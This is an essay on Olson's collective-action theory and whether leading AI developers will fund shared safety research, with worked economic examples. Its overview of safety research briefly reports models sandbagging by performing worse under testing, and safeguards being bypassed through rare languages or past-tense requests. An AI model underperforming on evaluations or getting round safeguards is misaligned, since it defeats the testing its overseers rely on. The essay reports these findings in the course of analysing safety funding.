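# Olson's privileged groups and whether leading AI companies will fund safety research for everyone

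## The argument and the background it needs

Mancur Olson was an American economist who studied when people or firms with a common interest act on it. He argued that members of large groups mostly don't, because each would rather leave the cost to the others. In 1965 he described an exception, which he called a privileged group. In such a group, one member gains enough from a common benefit to be better off paying for all of it, so everyone else can get the benefit without any agreement or tax.

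A few companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. All of these companies would probably lose from a catastrophe caused by such a model, and research on preventing one could help them all. If they form a privileged group, the company with the most to lose will fund the research out of self-interest and the others will get it free. Governments would then have less reason to pay for the research or to compel companies to do it.

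Written out, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Safety research is a collective good for AI developers: once one of them has it, nobody can keep it from the others.
2. The industry is concentrated, with most of its sales, profits or value in a few firms, so one developer has a large share of the group's gain from avoiding catastrophe.
3. That developer's stake, meaning the money value to it of having the research, exceeds the cost of some useful amount of research.
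4. Releasing the results does not cost the developer more than it gains by releasing them.
5. The developer will therefore not wait for others to pay.

Conclusion: the developer pays for the research, and all developers get it.

Premise 2 matters only as support for premise 3. A developer with a large share of the gain probably has a large stake, but whether that stake exceeds the cost of a research programme also depends on the size of the total gain, and a small share of an enormous gain could be enough. Premise 3 covers only "some useful amount" of research, so even if every premise holds, the conclusion is only that developers get some research, possibly much less than they would want if they could decide together.

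Premise 5 depends on a single developer having a big enough stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes the more common situation, in which some subgroup, perhaps much smaller than the whole group, would gain even if only its own members contributed. That subgroup then has its own collective problem, since each member would like the others to pay. A subgroup of one avoids this problem because it has no other members to wait for.

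The argument's five premises do not assume goodwill. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind on their public-spirited aims, then points out that these are private companies with an incentive to beat competitors and gain market share. The premises are compatible with that incentive, and much of their appeal is that, if they are true, self-interest is enough for a leading company to fund safety research for everyone.

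### What safety research is

Safety research is work on preventing harm from AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, covers three kinds that give a fair idea of the field.

One kind of safety research is testing for dangerous abilities. Before releasing a model, a developer checks whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. Some tests are fixed sets of questions and tasks. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which people act as attackers and look for ways to misuse the model. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But good tests are getting harder to build. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and in experiments some have performed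 worse when tested than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging.

A second kind concerns training models to do what their developers intend. Training optimises a mathematical objective that captures only part of that intention. A model may learn to predict the next word of a text, for example, when the company wants accurate and helpful answers. Developers then train the model further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. These corrections do not always carry over to new inputs. Bengio and colleagues note, for example, that users have got round safeguards by writing in a language that is rare in the training data, and that researchers have done so by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

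The third kind, interpretability, consists of tools for inspecting a model's internals. A model has billions or trillions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. A tool that could do this reliably might show that a model had learned something dangerous even if this never appeared in testing. Current tools depend on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

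Companies do a lot of safety research themselves. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), a study of 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, describes corporate research as increasingly dominant and focused on training and testing models before release, with much less attention to what happens once people are using them.

### The leading developers

That study counted Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the leading companies. Leading developers are the few companies that train the most capable models. In October 2026 the clearest cases are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also belong on most lists, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek trail them. The group has no clear boundary. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework, a document in which a developer describes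 how it will manage the risks of more capable models.

Cost is one reason the group is small. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that this cost has grown roughly 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Having only a few leading companies does not establish premise 2, however. Five developers with equal stakes would each get a fifth of the gain from avoiding catastrophe, which may or may not be enough to make funding the research alone worthwhile. Premise 2 depends on how unequal the stakes are, and the number of companies does not determine that.

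### Collective goods and free riding

Suppose a developer spends $20 million (an invented figure) on a reliable test for sandbagging and publishes it. A second developer can run the test on its own models without leaving less of it for the first, a property economists call non-rivalry. The test is also non-excludable, meaning the first developer cannot stop the second from using it, since anyone can read the paper.

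In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper from Oxford and several partner organisations, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues sort goods by whether people can be excluded from them and whether one person's use leaves less for others. A stable climate is a public good in their sense, because no one can be excluded from it and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Ocean fish stocks are open to everyone, but one country's catch leaves less for the rest. A satellite network can serve many users at once, but its owner can shut people out. Olson's collective good is a slightly broader category, because he required only that members of the group cannot feasibly exclude one another. Published safety research meets both definitions.

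Suppose five developers would each gain $10 million from having the test. Together they would gain $50 million from a test that costs $20 million, but no developer will spend $20 million to gain $10 million. If they split the bill equally, each pays $4 million and comes out $6 million ahead, yet each would do even better by keeping its $4 million and letting the other four pay. Enjoying a collective good while leaving others to pay for it is called free riding, and if all five try it, there is no test. If one developer would instead gain $30 million, it comes out ahead even if it pays the whole bill. This is the privileged case, in which the test exists even though the other four still free ride.

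Blomquist and colleagues note that the inputs to safety research (computing power, research funding and specialised staff) are all rivalrous and excludable. An engineer who works on the sandbagging test, for example, is not working on something else. The developer that does the research bears the cost itself, and only the resulting knowledge is shared.

### Doing the research and releasing it

The developer in the example decided to pay for the test and then decided to publish it. Olson's standard cases involve only the first decision. *Collective action* (Olson 2008), a dictionary entry that restates his theory, gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imports of their crop. Once it is in place, every grower gets the higher price, including those who paid nothing to the organisation that lobbied for the tariff, and the farmers who did pay cannot choose whether the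 others benefit.

An AI company can keep a result to itself, at least for a while, and the result is not a collective good until the company releases it. Premise 1 therefore holds for shared safety research, meaning work whose results a developer releases for others to use, but it is doubtful for safety research in general. Blomquist and colleagues think that intellectual property can restrict the knowledge temporarily, but that it eventually influences practice across a field with a habit of open publication. That supports a weaker version of premise 1, in which secrecy delays free riding without preventing it. The length of the delay matters a good deal because models improve month to month.

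Bengio and colleagues observe that developers know which safety problems arose during development and how their models did on internal evaluations, but have not disclosed much of this information. Companies therefore do some safety work without publishing the results, though it is unclear from this how much of the unpublished material other developers could use.

The two decisions also have different payoffs. A company that does safety research benefits even if it keeps the results private, because its own models become less likely to cause a disaster. Releasing the research makes rivals' models safer, which benefits the company only if a rival's disaster would hurt it too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of when profit-maximising firms would slow AI development without government intervention, makes the strong assumption that a disaster permanently ends the profits of both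 firms in the model. Under that assumption, a company has a direct financial interest in its rival's safety. If a disaster ruined only the company that caused it, its rivals might even profit.

So premise 3 could be true and the conclusion still false, because a developer with an enormous stake might spend heavily on safety research and publish none of it. This is why the argument has a separate premise about release, premise 4, which Olson didn't need for tariffs. So any losses from helping competitors bear on premise 4, not premise 3.

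### The case that developers underinvest

Most writers on the subject expect the opposite. Blomquist and colleagues make the free-rider argument that a company pays for safety measures out of its own budget but cannot capture all the benefits. Companies, countries and research institutions may all hold back because they know they can benefit from what others spend, leaving total investment below what would be best for society.

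Bengio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Much of the harm from AI falls on people other than the developer and its customers, and it is often diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. When an AI system makes it possible to create non-consensual intimate imagery, for example, the victims suffer harm that the developer does not. Competition adds to the problem, since a company that delays a release for further testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. They say only that all this "may" happen, and they note that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is limited evidence so far on how well these work over the long term.

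These are two separate problems, and Olson's exception addresses only the first. In the free-rider case, other developers benefit from the research too, but a developer with a big enough stake will fund it anyway. In the second case, the harm falls on people outside the industry, so a company has a smaller stake in preventing it. Even a monopolist with no rivals to free ride on its work would underinvest for this reason.

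*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) analyses a market in which one company provides an AI model to several competing firms, which build products on it. The provider's safety work benefits all of those firms, and each firm can do further safety training that benefits only itself. The provider may invest less in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because the fees it negotiates do not fully pay it for the value of that work. Free riding by rival providers cannot be the cause, because the basic version of the analysis has only one provider. The competing firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. Competition in this setting therefore encourages safety work that benefits only the firm doing it, not the shared kind that the privileged-group argument is about. The analysis covers lower-impact errors such as toxic output or unqualified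 advice and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, so it is better evidence that providers can underinvest for this reason than of how much they would underinvest in the research at issue here.

The type of research probably matters as well. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) identifies exploratory safety research, which has large upfront costs and benefits that spill over to others, as what markets are most likely to undersupply, and recommends public grants and perhaps mandatory insurance. It leaves open how much of the research that AI will require is exploratory rather than incremental. Large upfront costs matter for premise 3 because a developer that pays alone has to cover all of them before anyone benefits.

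Blomquist and colleagues discuss Olson's exception, but they apply it to states. A great power pursuing its own interests might provide some AI safety for the whole world, for example by setting and enforcing standards that mainly serve itself. They add that great powers acting separately could also speed up the race between them, which would reduce the benefit.

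## Olson's test for whether one member will pay alone

Premise 3 compares one developer's stake with the cost of some useful amount of research. The comparison comes from Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which separates the question of whether a member would gain by paying for any of a collective good from the question of how much it would buy if it bought some. Even the best amount a member could buy may leave it worse off than buying nothing, because the first unit of a collective good tends to cost far more than later ones.

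### Deriving the condition

Olson's example is a group of property owners lobbying for a tax rebate. The amount of the collective good, T, is the rebate per dollar of assessed property value. The group's total gain, V, is that rebate multiplied by the total assessed value of the group's property, so an owner with a tenth of that value gets a tenth of the gain. For shared safety research, T would be the amount of research and V would be its total value in money to all developers.

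Write Fᵢ for a member's share, Vᵢ for its stake and C for the total cost. The stake is the share multiplied by the group's gain. If the member pays for everything, its net gain, which Olson calls its advantage, is

Aᵢ = Vᵢ − C

Both the stake and the cost rise as the amount rises. The member should therefore keep buying as long as another unit adds more to its stake than to its bill, and stop where the two additions are equal. That point is

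dVᵢ/dT = dC/dT

Olson treats the share as fixed, so each unit adds to the member's stake its share of what the unit adds to the group's gain:

Fᵢ × dV/dT = dC/dT

A member with a 40% share of the group's benefit stops buying when the next $1 it spends brings the group $2.50, because its own share of that is $1. It ignores the $1.50 that goes to the other members, so it buys less than would be best for the group.

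This gives the stopping point but not whether to start. The member comes out ahead at that amount only if its stake exceeds the total cost, Vᵢ > C. Dividing both sides by V gives Olson's condition:

Fᵢ > C/V

The member's share of the group's gain must be larger than the total cost divided by the group's total gain. If a member fails this test at the amount of the good that gives it the highest net gain, it fails at every amount.

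Olson's test measures costs and benefits in money. He noted that members who want something other than money would have to compare the cost with their satisfaction instead, which complicates the result. The monetary version is probably accurate enough for companies deciding whether research will protect their profits.

Olson also checked the rule against a case familiar to economists, in which firms gain from a higher price but sell less. A higher price is an exclusive good, unlike the rebate. Suppose a 1% cut in an industry's output raises the price by 4%. Then only a firm with more than a quarter of the industry's sales gains by cutting its output. With a thousand equal firms, a 1% cut would have to raise the price by 1,000% before any of them gained by cutting its output. This matches the theory of the French economist Augustin Cournot, which Olson regarded as a special case of his own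 theory.

### An example with five developers

In an invented example, a safety research project costs $300 million and is worth $1 billion in total to five developers, who receive 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8% of that benefit. The threshold for paying alone is 300/1,000, or 30%, and only the first developer's share is above it.

| Developer | Share | Stake | Net gain if it pays for everything | Net gain if the first developer pays |
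|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | $400 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Second | 25% | $250 million | −$50 million | $250 million |
| Third | 15% | $150 million | −$150 million | $150 million |
| Fourth | 12% | $120 million | −$180 million | $120 million |
| Fifth | 8% | $80 million | −$220 million | $80 million |

The first developer pays, so the group is privileged. That developer ends up with a smaller net gain than the second, third or fourth, but it still pays because it would gain nothing if nobody paid.

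The result is fairly sensitive to the estimate of V. If the project were worth $750 million to the group instead of $1 billion, the first developer's stake would be $300 million and it would only break even. At any lower value, it would not pay for the project alone. A company applying the test to research on catastrophic risk would have to guess at V, and in this example a guess more than a third too high would give the wrong answer.

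So far the project has had a fixed size. To illustrate the second question, suppose the developers can buy it in units, each worth $100 million to the group, and that T units cost 100 + 2T² million dollars. The 100 is the set-up cost of hiring a team and building tools before there are any results. Ten units cost $300 million and are worth $1 billion, as before. At T units, one more costs about 4T million dollars, and the first developer gets $40 million from each, so it gains most by buying ten. It would come out ahead with anything between about 3 and 17 units, a range corresponding to one that Olson marks on his diagram.

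The second developer gets $25 million from each unit, so its best amount is 6.25 units. That amount would bring it about $156 million but cost about $178 million, a loss of about $22 million. At these costs, no developer with a share below about 28% would pay for any amount alone.

This result depends mostly on the set-up cost. Without it, the second developer would gain by paying alone, and so would the fifth, which would buy 2 units for $8 million and get $16 million of value. Every group would then be privileged in a trivial sense. Some safety research is cheap to start, such as adding questions to an existing test, and many developers could pass Olson's test for that kind. The exploratory research that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* expects markets to undersupply has large upfront costs, which make the test much harder to pass.

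### Privileged, intermediate and latent groups

Olson uses this test to sort groups into three kinds. A privileged group has at least one member that passes it, as the first developer does here.

In an intermediate group, no member gets a large enough share of the benefit to pay for the good alone, but there are few enough members that each notices whether another is helping. Olson thinks the result is indeterminate. If the members are already sharing the cost and one stops paying, the others' costs rise noticeably. They may then stop too, and the first member would lose the good. It might foresee this and keep paying. "He might; or he might not," Olson writes. An intermediate group also needs at least tacit coordination to get any of the good, and coordination has its own costs.

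In a latent group, one member's contribution makes no significant difference to any other member, so nobody reacts when someone fails to contribute. Such a group gets none of the collective good unless its members have a separate incentive to contribute. Olson calls this a selective incentive because it rewards or punishes members individually.

The same five developers can fall into different kinds depending on what the project costs. The table keeps the project's value at $1 billion.

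| Cost of the project | Threshold | Who would pay alone | Fewest developers whose stakes together exceed the cost | Kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 million | 7% | All five | 1 | Privileged |
| $200 million | 20% | First and second | 1 | Privileged |
| $300 million | 30% | First | 1 | Privileged |
| $450 million | 45% | None | 2 | Intermediate |
| $850 million | 85% | None | 4 | Intermediate |

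The last two rows assume that the developers can tell whether the others are paying. Olson defines noticeability by what members know under the existing arrangements, not by their number alone. An AI company can see what its rivals publish, but it usually can't see their spending on unpublished work or what they have decided not to do. Five developers that can't observe each other's contributions might therefore behave more like a latent group than their number suggests.

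### Why Olson claims only a presumption

When a member's share exceeds the threshold, Olson says there is a "presumption" that the group will get the good. He explains why this is only a presumption in a footnote about a group in which every member would gain by paying the whole cost. Each member knows that the others would also pay if they had to, so each might refuse and wait. Bargaining over who pays could fail in the same way. Olson thinks such a failure is unlikely to last, since all the members would have to keep making the same mistake.

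Twenty years later, Diekmann (1985) analysed this situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. One volunteer is enough to provide the good for everyone, and if nobody volunteers, everyone loses. No player has a choice that is best whatever the others do. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, lists the investment decision in one of Olson's privileged groups with two or more willing members as an application of the game.

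Suppose five developers each have a stake of $200 million in a project that costs $70 million, so all of them pass Olson's test. A developer that volunteers is sure of a net $130 million. A developer that waits gets $200 million if at least one of the other four volunteers, and otherwise nothing. The two options are equally good when the chance that all four others wait is 70/200, or 35%. If each waits with the same probability q, then q⁴ = 0.35, which makes q about 0.77. The chance that all five wait and the group gets nothing is q⁵, or about 27%.

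In general, with N players, a cost K and a stake U, each player holds back with probability

q = (K/U)^(1/(N−1))

This is an equilibrium, since no player can do better by changing only its own behaviour. So waiting need not be the mistake Olson supposes in his footnote. Even when each developer responds sensibly to the others, more than a quarter of the time the group goes without a project that any one of them would have paid for. With two such developers instead of five, the chance of getting nothing is about 12%. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, connect the greater chance that a larger group has no volunteer with Olson's claim that larger groups are less likely to act.

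The game also has five better equilibria. In each, one developer pays and the other four don't. In the equal-stakes version, though, nothing determines which developer pays.

Unequal stakes may not solve this problem, because in the equilibrium where players act at random, the developer with more to gain is less likely to pay. The first two developers would each pay alone for the $200 million project in the table. The second is indifferent between paying and waiting only if the first holds back with probability 200/250, or 80%. The first is indifferent only if the second holds back with probability 200/400, or 50%. The chance that neither pays is therefore 40%.

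Diekmann thought real people were unlikely to behave this way. He contrasted that behavior with the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people who can't communicate settle on whichever outcome stands out, which here would be the one where the strongest player acts. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's formal theory of choosing among equilibria also predicts that the strongest player will act.

He tested the two predictions on 328 students at the University of Mannheim and counted the 301 who understood the game well enough. Acting cost some players fewer points than others, and every player got 100 points if anyone acted. In pairs where acting cost one player 20 points and the other 80, the low-cost player would hold back 80% of the time in the random equilibrium. In the experiment, low-cost players held back 16% of the time and high-cost players 93%. This is strong evidence against the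 paradox and fairly good evidence for Olson's presumption when one member stands out.

The evidence is weaker for groups of five. A player with a cost of 40, grouped with four whose cost was 50, held back 70% of the time, about as often as players in groups of equals (72%). The gap was small, so this may show only that a slight advantage isn't enough to mark someone as the one who should act. In the $200 million example, the cost is half of the first developer's stake and four-fifths of the second's, a wider gap than 40 against 50 but narrower than 20 against 80. The students also played once, for about $6. Diekmann and Przepiorka are more optimistic about unequal groups in *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2018).

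Some people would rather help than wait for someone else to do it. Bergstrom and colleagues put students in groups where one member had missed out on a $10 bonus and any other member could give up a small sum to help. They estimated that between 15 and 36% of subjects preferred to be the one who helped. The share was highest when helping cost $1 and the experimenters announced who had paid, and lowest when it cost $4 and was anonymous. An AI company might also want credit for publishing safety research. But only the company that pays gets the credit, so this motive is closer to a selective incentive than to Olson's exception for privileged groups.

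In the basic game everyone decides once, at the same moment, whereas AI companies decide repeatedly and can watch what their rivals release. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, analyses a version in which players can see each other's behaviour and must decide how long to wait in the hope that someone else will act. For safety research, this kind of delay is probably a more realistic failure than the work never being done. Delay could still be harmful if the research is needed before a particular model comes out.

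In the original $300 million example, only the first developer would pay alone, so it has no reason to wait for another to cover the whole cost. It might still hold out in the hope that the second and third, whose stakes add up to $400 million, will split the bill. But they would first have to agree to do so, and until they did, the first would be giving up $100 million by waiting. Olson's presumption therefore looks strongest when exactly one member passes the test, and it weakens as more members do.

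### Hardin's criticism

Olson concluded that the larger a group is, the less it will further its common interests. Russell Hardin, a political scientist, argued in *Collective Action* (1982) that the number of members is the wrong thing to look at. Wikisum's *Hardin*, a set of old graduate-student notes on the book, summarises his alternative, which uses k, the size of the smallest subgroup that would gain from providing the good without outside help. A group is privileged if k is 1 and latent if k is more than 1. Intermediate groups are those where k is only slightly above 1. Hardin's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free riding relies on the same idea.

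In the fourth column of the table above, k ranges from 1 to 4 across the projects, while the number of developers stays at five. k also depends on how the stakes are distributed. If the five developers had equal shares of 20%, it would take two of them to pay for the $300 million project. According to Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, Hardin proved that this subgroup gets smaller as a group becomes more unequal. In their example, computer users want a $125 software package and the average user would give $5. If all users are alike, it takes 25 of them to buy it. In a group of 100 with a modest spread around the same average, it takes 20, and in a group of 10,000 it takes 16, because a larger group contains more people who would give well above the average.

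Hardin's point is correct, and Olson already concedes much of it. He says it is "not strictly accurate" to make the outcome depend solely on the number of members, and that a group is more likely to get a good if its members' interests are very unequal or the good is very valuable relative to its cost. He adds in a footnote that he could have derived the condition from the individual's costs and benefits alone, without mentioning the group's gain. He kept the group in the formula because he wanted to study the effect of group size.

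That footnote matters because the share form of the condition can mislead. Suppose five more developers join the example, each with a stake of $100 million, and nothing else changes. The first developer's share falls from 40% to about 27%, which is below the original threshold of 30%. But the group's gain has risen to $1.5 billion, so the threshold has fallen to 20%. The first developer still pays, because its stake is still $400 million and the cost is still $300 million.

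Olson also considered a good cheap enough for one member of a small group to buy, where millions of people then join the group without raising the good's cost. He accepts that the one member will still buy it, but he calls the case empirically trivial and adds that the amount would be a minute fraction of what the enlarged group would want. He could have excluded the case by defining such groups as small, but he saw that this would make the theory true by definition. Instead, he proposed as an empirical hypothesis that the goods large groups want cost more than any one member's small part of the benefit.

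Oliver and Marwell think this hypothesis is wrong for many goods. They say Olson's claim about group size clearly holds only when the cost of a good rises in proportion to the number of people who use it, as with shared computer terminals at $500 each. Buying one terminal for a department of 10 is worthwhile only to someone who values full access at more than $5,000, and in a department of 100 the figure is $50,000. By contrast, when they bought a compiler (software that turns code into something a computer can run) for their own research, the licence covered the whole machine, so they let everyone use it at no extra cost to themselves.

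Published safety research is much more like the compiler, since a test costs the same to develop whether 5 or 50 companies run it. Oliver and Marwell expect larger groups to do better at providing goods of this kind. Suppose 1 in 100 computer users is willing and able to pay for a network connection that everyone at their site can use. A site with 10 users has about a 10% chance of getting the connection, a site with 100 has about a 60% chance, and a site with 1,000 is almost certain to get it. This calculation assumes that adding a user doesn't change the others' interest in the connection. That is reasonable for computer users, but a new AI company may take customers from existing companies and so reduce the stake that would have led one of them to pay for the research.

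## How much is supplied, and who pays

In the example where the five developers can buy research in units, the first developer buys ten and stops. An eleventh unit would be worth $100 million to the group and cost only $42 million. The group would gain most from 25 units, so this privileged group gets only 40% of its optimal amount.

The 40% matches the first developer's share because of the cost and benefit curves in this example. On other plausible curves, a privileged group gets much less.

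### Supply under two benefit curves

Let x be total spending on shared safety research, and suppose the group's gain rises with the natural logarithm of spending:

V = S × ln(x/m)

S is a sum of money that sets how valuable the research is, and m is the least spending that produces anything useful. On this curve, every doubling of spending adds the same amount to the gain. One more dollar adds S/x dollars, so the group optimum, where the last dollar adds exactly one dollar, is x = S. By Olson's rule, a member with share F that pays alone stops where F × S/x = 1, which is

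x = F × S

On the logarithmic curve, supply divided by the group optimum equals F, the largest member's share. If S is $1 billion and the shares are still 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8%, the optimum is $1 billion, the first developer spends $400 million, and the other four pay nothing.

Those amounts don't depend on m, but whether the first developer spends anything does. If m is $100 million, the first developer's stake when it spends its best amount is about $555 million, $155 million more than it pays. If m were above about $147 million, the developer would do better to spend nothing, and supply would be zero.

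Now suppose that the gain rises with the square root of spending:

V = k√x

One more dollar of spending adds k/(2√x) to the group's benefit, so the group optimum is (k/2)². A member with share F of the benefit stops spending at (Fk/2)², which is F² of the optimum. If the optimum is again $1 billion, the first developer spends $160 million, or 16% of it.

On both curves, the first developer stops when its last dollar brings the group $2.50. Spending would have to rise to 2.5 times that level on the logarithmic curve, and 6.25 times on the square-root curve, before the last dollar brought the group only $1. The first developer leaves a larger share of the worthwhile research undone when returns diminish more slowly. If the gain rises with spending to the power a, the first developer supplies a fraction F^(1/(1−a)) of the optimum, which is less than 3% at a = 3/4. Nobody knows how fast returns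 to safety research diminish, so these percentages are illustrations.

The group loses less than the shortfall in spending suggests, because the first dollars do the most good. On the logarithmic curve, the first developer's $400 million brings the group a net gain of about $986 million, or 76% of the possible $1,303 million. On the square-root curve, the group gets 64% of the possible gain. This is probably the strongest argument for relying on a privileged group.

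But this optimum is based only on the research's value to the five companies. If the research were worth ten times as much to society as to them, $400 million would be 4% of the social optimum on the logarithmic curve.

### "Exploitation" of the great by the small

The table uses the logarithmic curve with m at $100 million. The third column shows the amount of research beyond which it would not be in each developer's own interest to pay for more. The last column shows the result if all five split the cost of $1 billion of research in proportion to their shares.

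| Developer | Share | Wants no more research beyond | Spends | Net gain | Net gain if all five share the cost of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | $400 million | $400 million | $155 million | $521 million |
| Second | 25% | $250 million | 0 | $347 million | $326 million |
| Third | 15% | $150 million | 0 | $208 million | $195 million |
| Fourth | 12% | $120 million | 0 | $166 million | $156 million |
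| Fifth | 8% | $80 million | 0 | $111 million | $104 million |

The amounts in the third column add up to exactly $1 billion, but the developers would not spend that much in total. The research that the first developer pays for reaches the others too, so once it has spent $400 million, the second developer already has more than it would have bought for itself. Another dollar would bring the second developer about 63 cents in benefit. Olson therefore rejects the inference that if every developer bought what it wanted, the group would reach its optimum and each would pay in proportion to its benefit.

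The first developer therefore bears the whole cost and gets 40% of the benefit, though its benefit still exceeds its cost. Olson called this pattern the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He used the word only for a mismatch between benefits and sacrifices, and said its moral overtones were unfortunate.

Olson also worked out that voluntary action would reach the group optimum only if members shared the cost of each additional unit in the same proportion as its benefit. He compares this with tenant farming. A tenant who gives the landlord part of the crop but buys all the fertiliser himself will use too little, and the solution is to split the fertiliser bill in the same proportion as the crop.

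The last column applies this rule. The other four developers would each be slightly worse off than when the first pays for everything, losing about $50 million between them, while the first would gain about $366 million. The first, which is the largest, could easily afford to get their agreement by covering more than its 40% of the cost, but it would then still be paying a disproportionate share.

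The first developer might instead threaten to cut its spending unless the others contribute. Olson argues that such threats are weak because the large member loses more from a cut, since its share of the benefit is bigger, and because even a successful threat gets only a small contribution from a small member.

His first reason leaves out the money the large member saves. If the first developer cut its spending from $400 million to $300 million, it would lose $115 million in benefits but save $100 million, so the cut would cost it about $15 million. The second developer would lose about $72 million and save nothing, so it would be better off contributing any smaller sum than accepting the cut. The threat is therefore cheaper to carry out, and more frightening, than Olson's note implies.

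He is right only that carrying out the threat would still hurt the first developer a little. A company that makes the decision only once has no reason to carry out the threat after the second developer has refused, but one that expects to face the same rivals every year might do so to make its next threat believable.

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, add a reason, specific to disasters, why a threat to stop paying is weak. They consider a threat by the United States to end its defence spending unless its allies paid more. If the Soviet Union was as dangerous as American policy assumed, the United States could lose its independence during the dispute, making any later savings worthless. A threat to stop funding research to prevent an AI catastrophe has the same weakness if the catastrophe would be permanent and might happen before the others gave in.

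### When money is limited

The formulas assume that a developer can always find money for a profitable project. That is reasonable for a company that can raise capital against the expected gain, but less so if safety research competes with other projects for limited cash. A developer that has already paid for a lot of shared research then has less money left and will be more reluctant to fund more. A developer that got the research free has more left and might fund some of its own. Economists call these income effects. Olson, who credited Zeckhauser with the point, expected them to keep the largest member from bearing the entire cost.

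The largest member still pays a disproportionate share. Olson and Zeckhauser imagine two allied countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, alike except that Big Atlantis has twice the population and twice the income. Suppose it also provides twice as much defence, as proportional sharing would require. An extra unit of defence protects both countries and costs each the same, but it is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis. They can't both be content with what they are spending, so Big Atlantis will buy more, or Little Atlantis less, or both.

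Suppose two developers have budgets of $700 million and $500 million, and each wants total spending on shared research to equal the amount it has left for its own projects. The first pays $300 million for shared research and the second pays $100 million, leaving each with $400 million. The first developer therefore pays 75% of the cost of shared research, although it has only 58% of the combined budget.

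If $50 million moves from the first company to the second, the first pays $250 million and the second $150 million. Total research is still $400 million, and each company still has $400 million left for other things. The economist Peter Warr proved in 1983 that moving money among members who all contribute changes neither the total supply nor what any of them spends on other things, a result now known as neutrality.

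Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, give a short proof. From one contributor's point of view, the money available is its own budget, wᵢ, plus the research that others pay for, G − gᵢ, where G is the total and gᵢ is its own contribution. If research is a good that it wants more of as it gets richer, each total G corresponds to exactly one amount of available money, hᵢ(G), at which it would choose that total. So for every contributor,

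wᵢ + G − gᵢ = hᵢ(G)

Adding this up over all n contributors gives

W + (n − 1)G = Σhᵢ(G)

W is the contributors' combined budget. The equation doesn't include how that budget is divided, so the division can't affect G. In the example, hᵢ(G) is 2G for both companies, so 1,200 + G = 4G and G is 400.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, generalised Warr's result and showed when it fails. A small transfer among contributors leaves total supply unchanged, but a large enough one changes who contributes, and then supply changes too. If the two budgets are $800 million and $400 million, the smaller company contributes nothing and total research is still $400 million. At $900 million and $300 million, the larger company pays for all the research, which rises to $450 million. Moving money to the larger company therefore raises supply once the smaller one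 has stopped contributing, because the smaller one has no contribution left to cut.

The companies that lose money this way may even gain overall. Faias and colleagues describe a result by Cornes and Sandler in which two non-contributors each give $1 to the only contributor, which spends part of the $2 on the collective good. If each non-contributor values the extra spending at more than $1, all three gain. This requires collective action, however, because neither non-contributor would give its dollar alone.

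Neutrality applies to transfers of money, not to shifts in stakes. A company that gains market share from a rival gets a bigger budget, but it also has more to lose in a catastrophe. On the logarithmic curve above, supply depends directly on the largest stake, so shifting stakes towards the first developer raises supply even if all five developers are rich enough that their budgets don't matter.

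Neutrality also fails in some cases where only money moves:

- Contributors may care about their own contribution as well as the total. *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (1986) concludes that the opposite assumption has "untenable implications". A company that learns from doing research itself, or gets credit for it, won't treat a rival's paper as a perfect substitute.
- A dollar may buy more research at one company than at another. Moving money towards the better researchers then changes the amount of research, even if it doesn't change what anyone spends.
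- Contributors may be large enough to affect prices. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality depends on contributors ignoring their effect on relative prices, and that it can fail even when they are all identical. The leading developers probably do affect the salaries of the few people who can do this work.

Burdens need not be disproportionate if each member spends everything it saves through others' contributions on more of the same good, since no member then cuts back. Olson and Zeckhauser think this may happen in an all-out war. Between 1941 and 1944, as American mobilisation added to Allied strength, Britain maintained its own war effort and may have increased it. Developers that believed a catastrophe was close might behave similarly, but supply would still fall short of the group optimum, because each would ignore the benefit to the others.

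### What outside funding adds

If the largest developer already pays for shared research, a government or charity that also pays may only replace its money. Economists call this crowding out. On the logarithmic curve, the first developer wants $400 million of research to exist and doesn't care who pays for it. If it receives a public grant of $300 million, it cuts its own spending to $100 million. Total research stays at $400 million, and the grant has in effect gone to the company's shareholders. Public money increases the total only once it exceeds $400 million.

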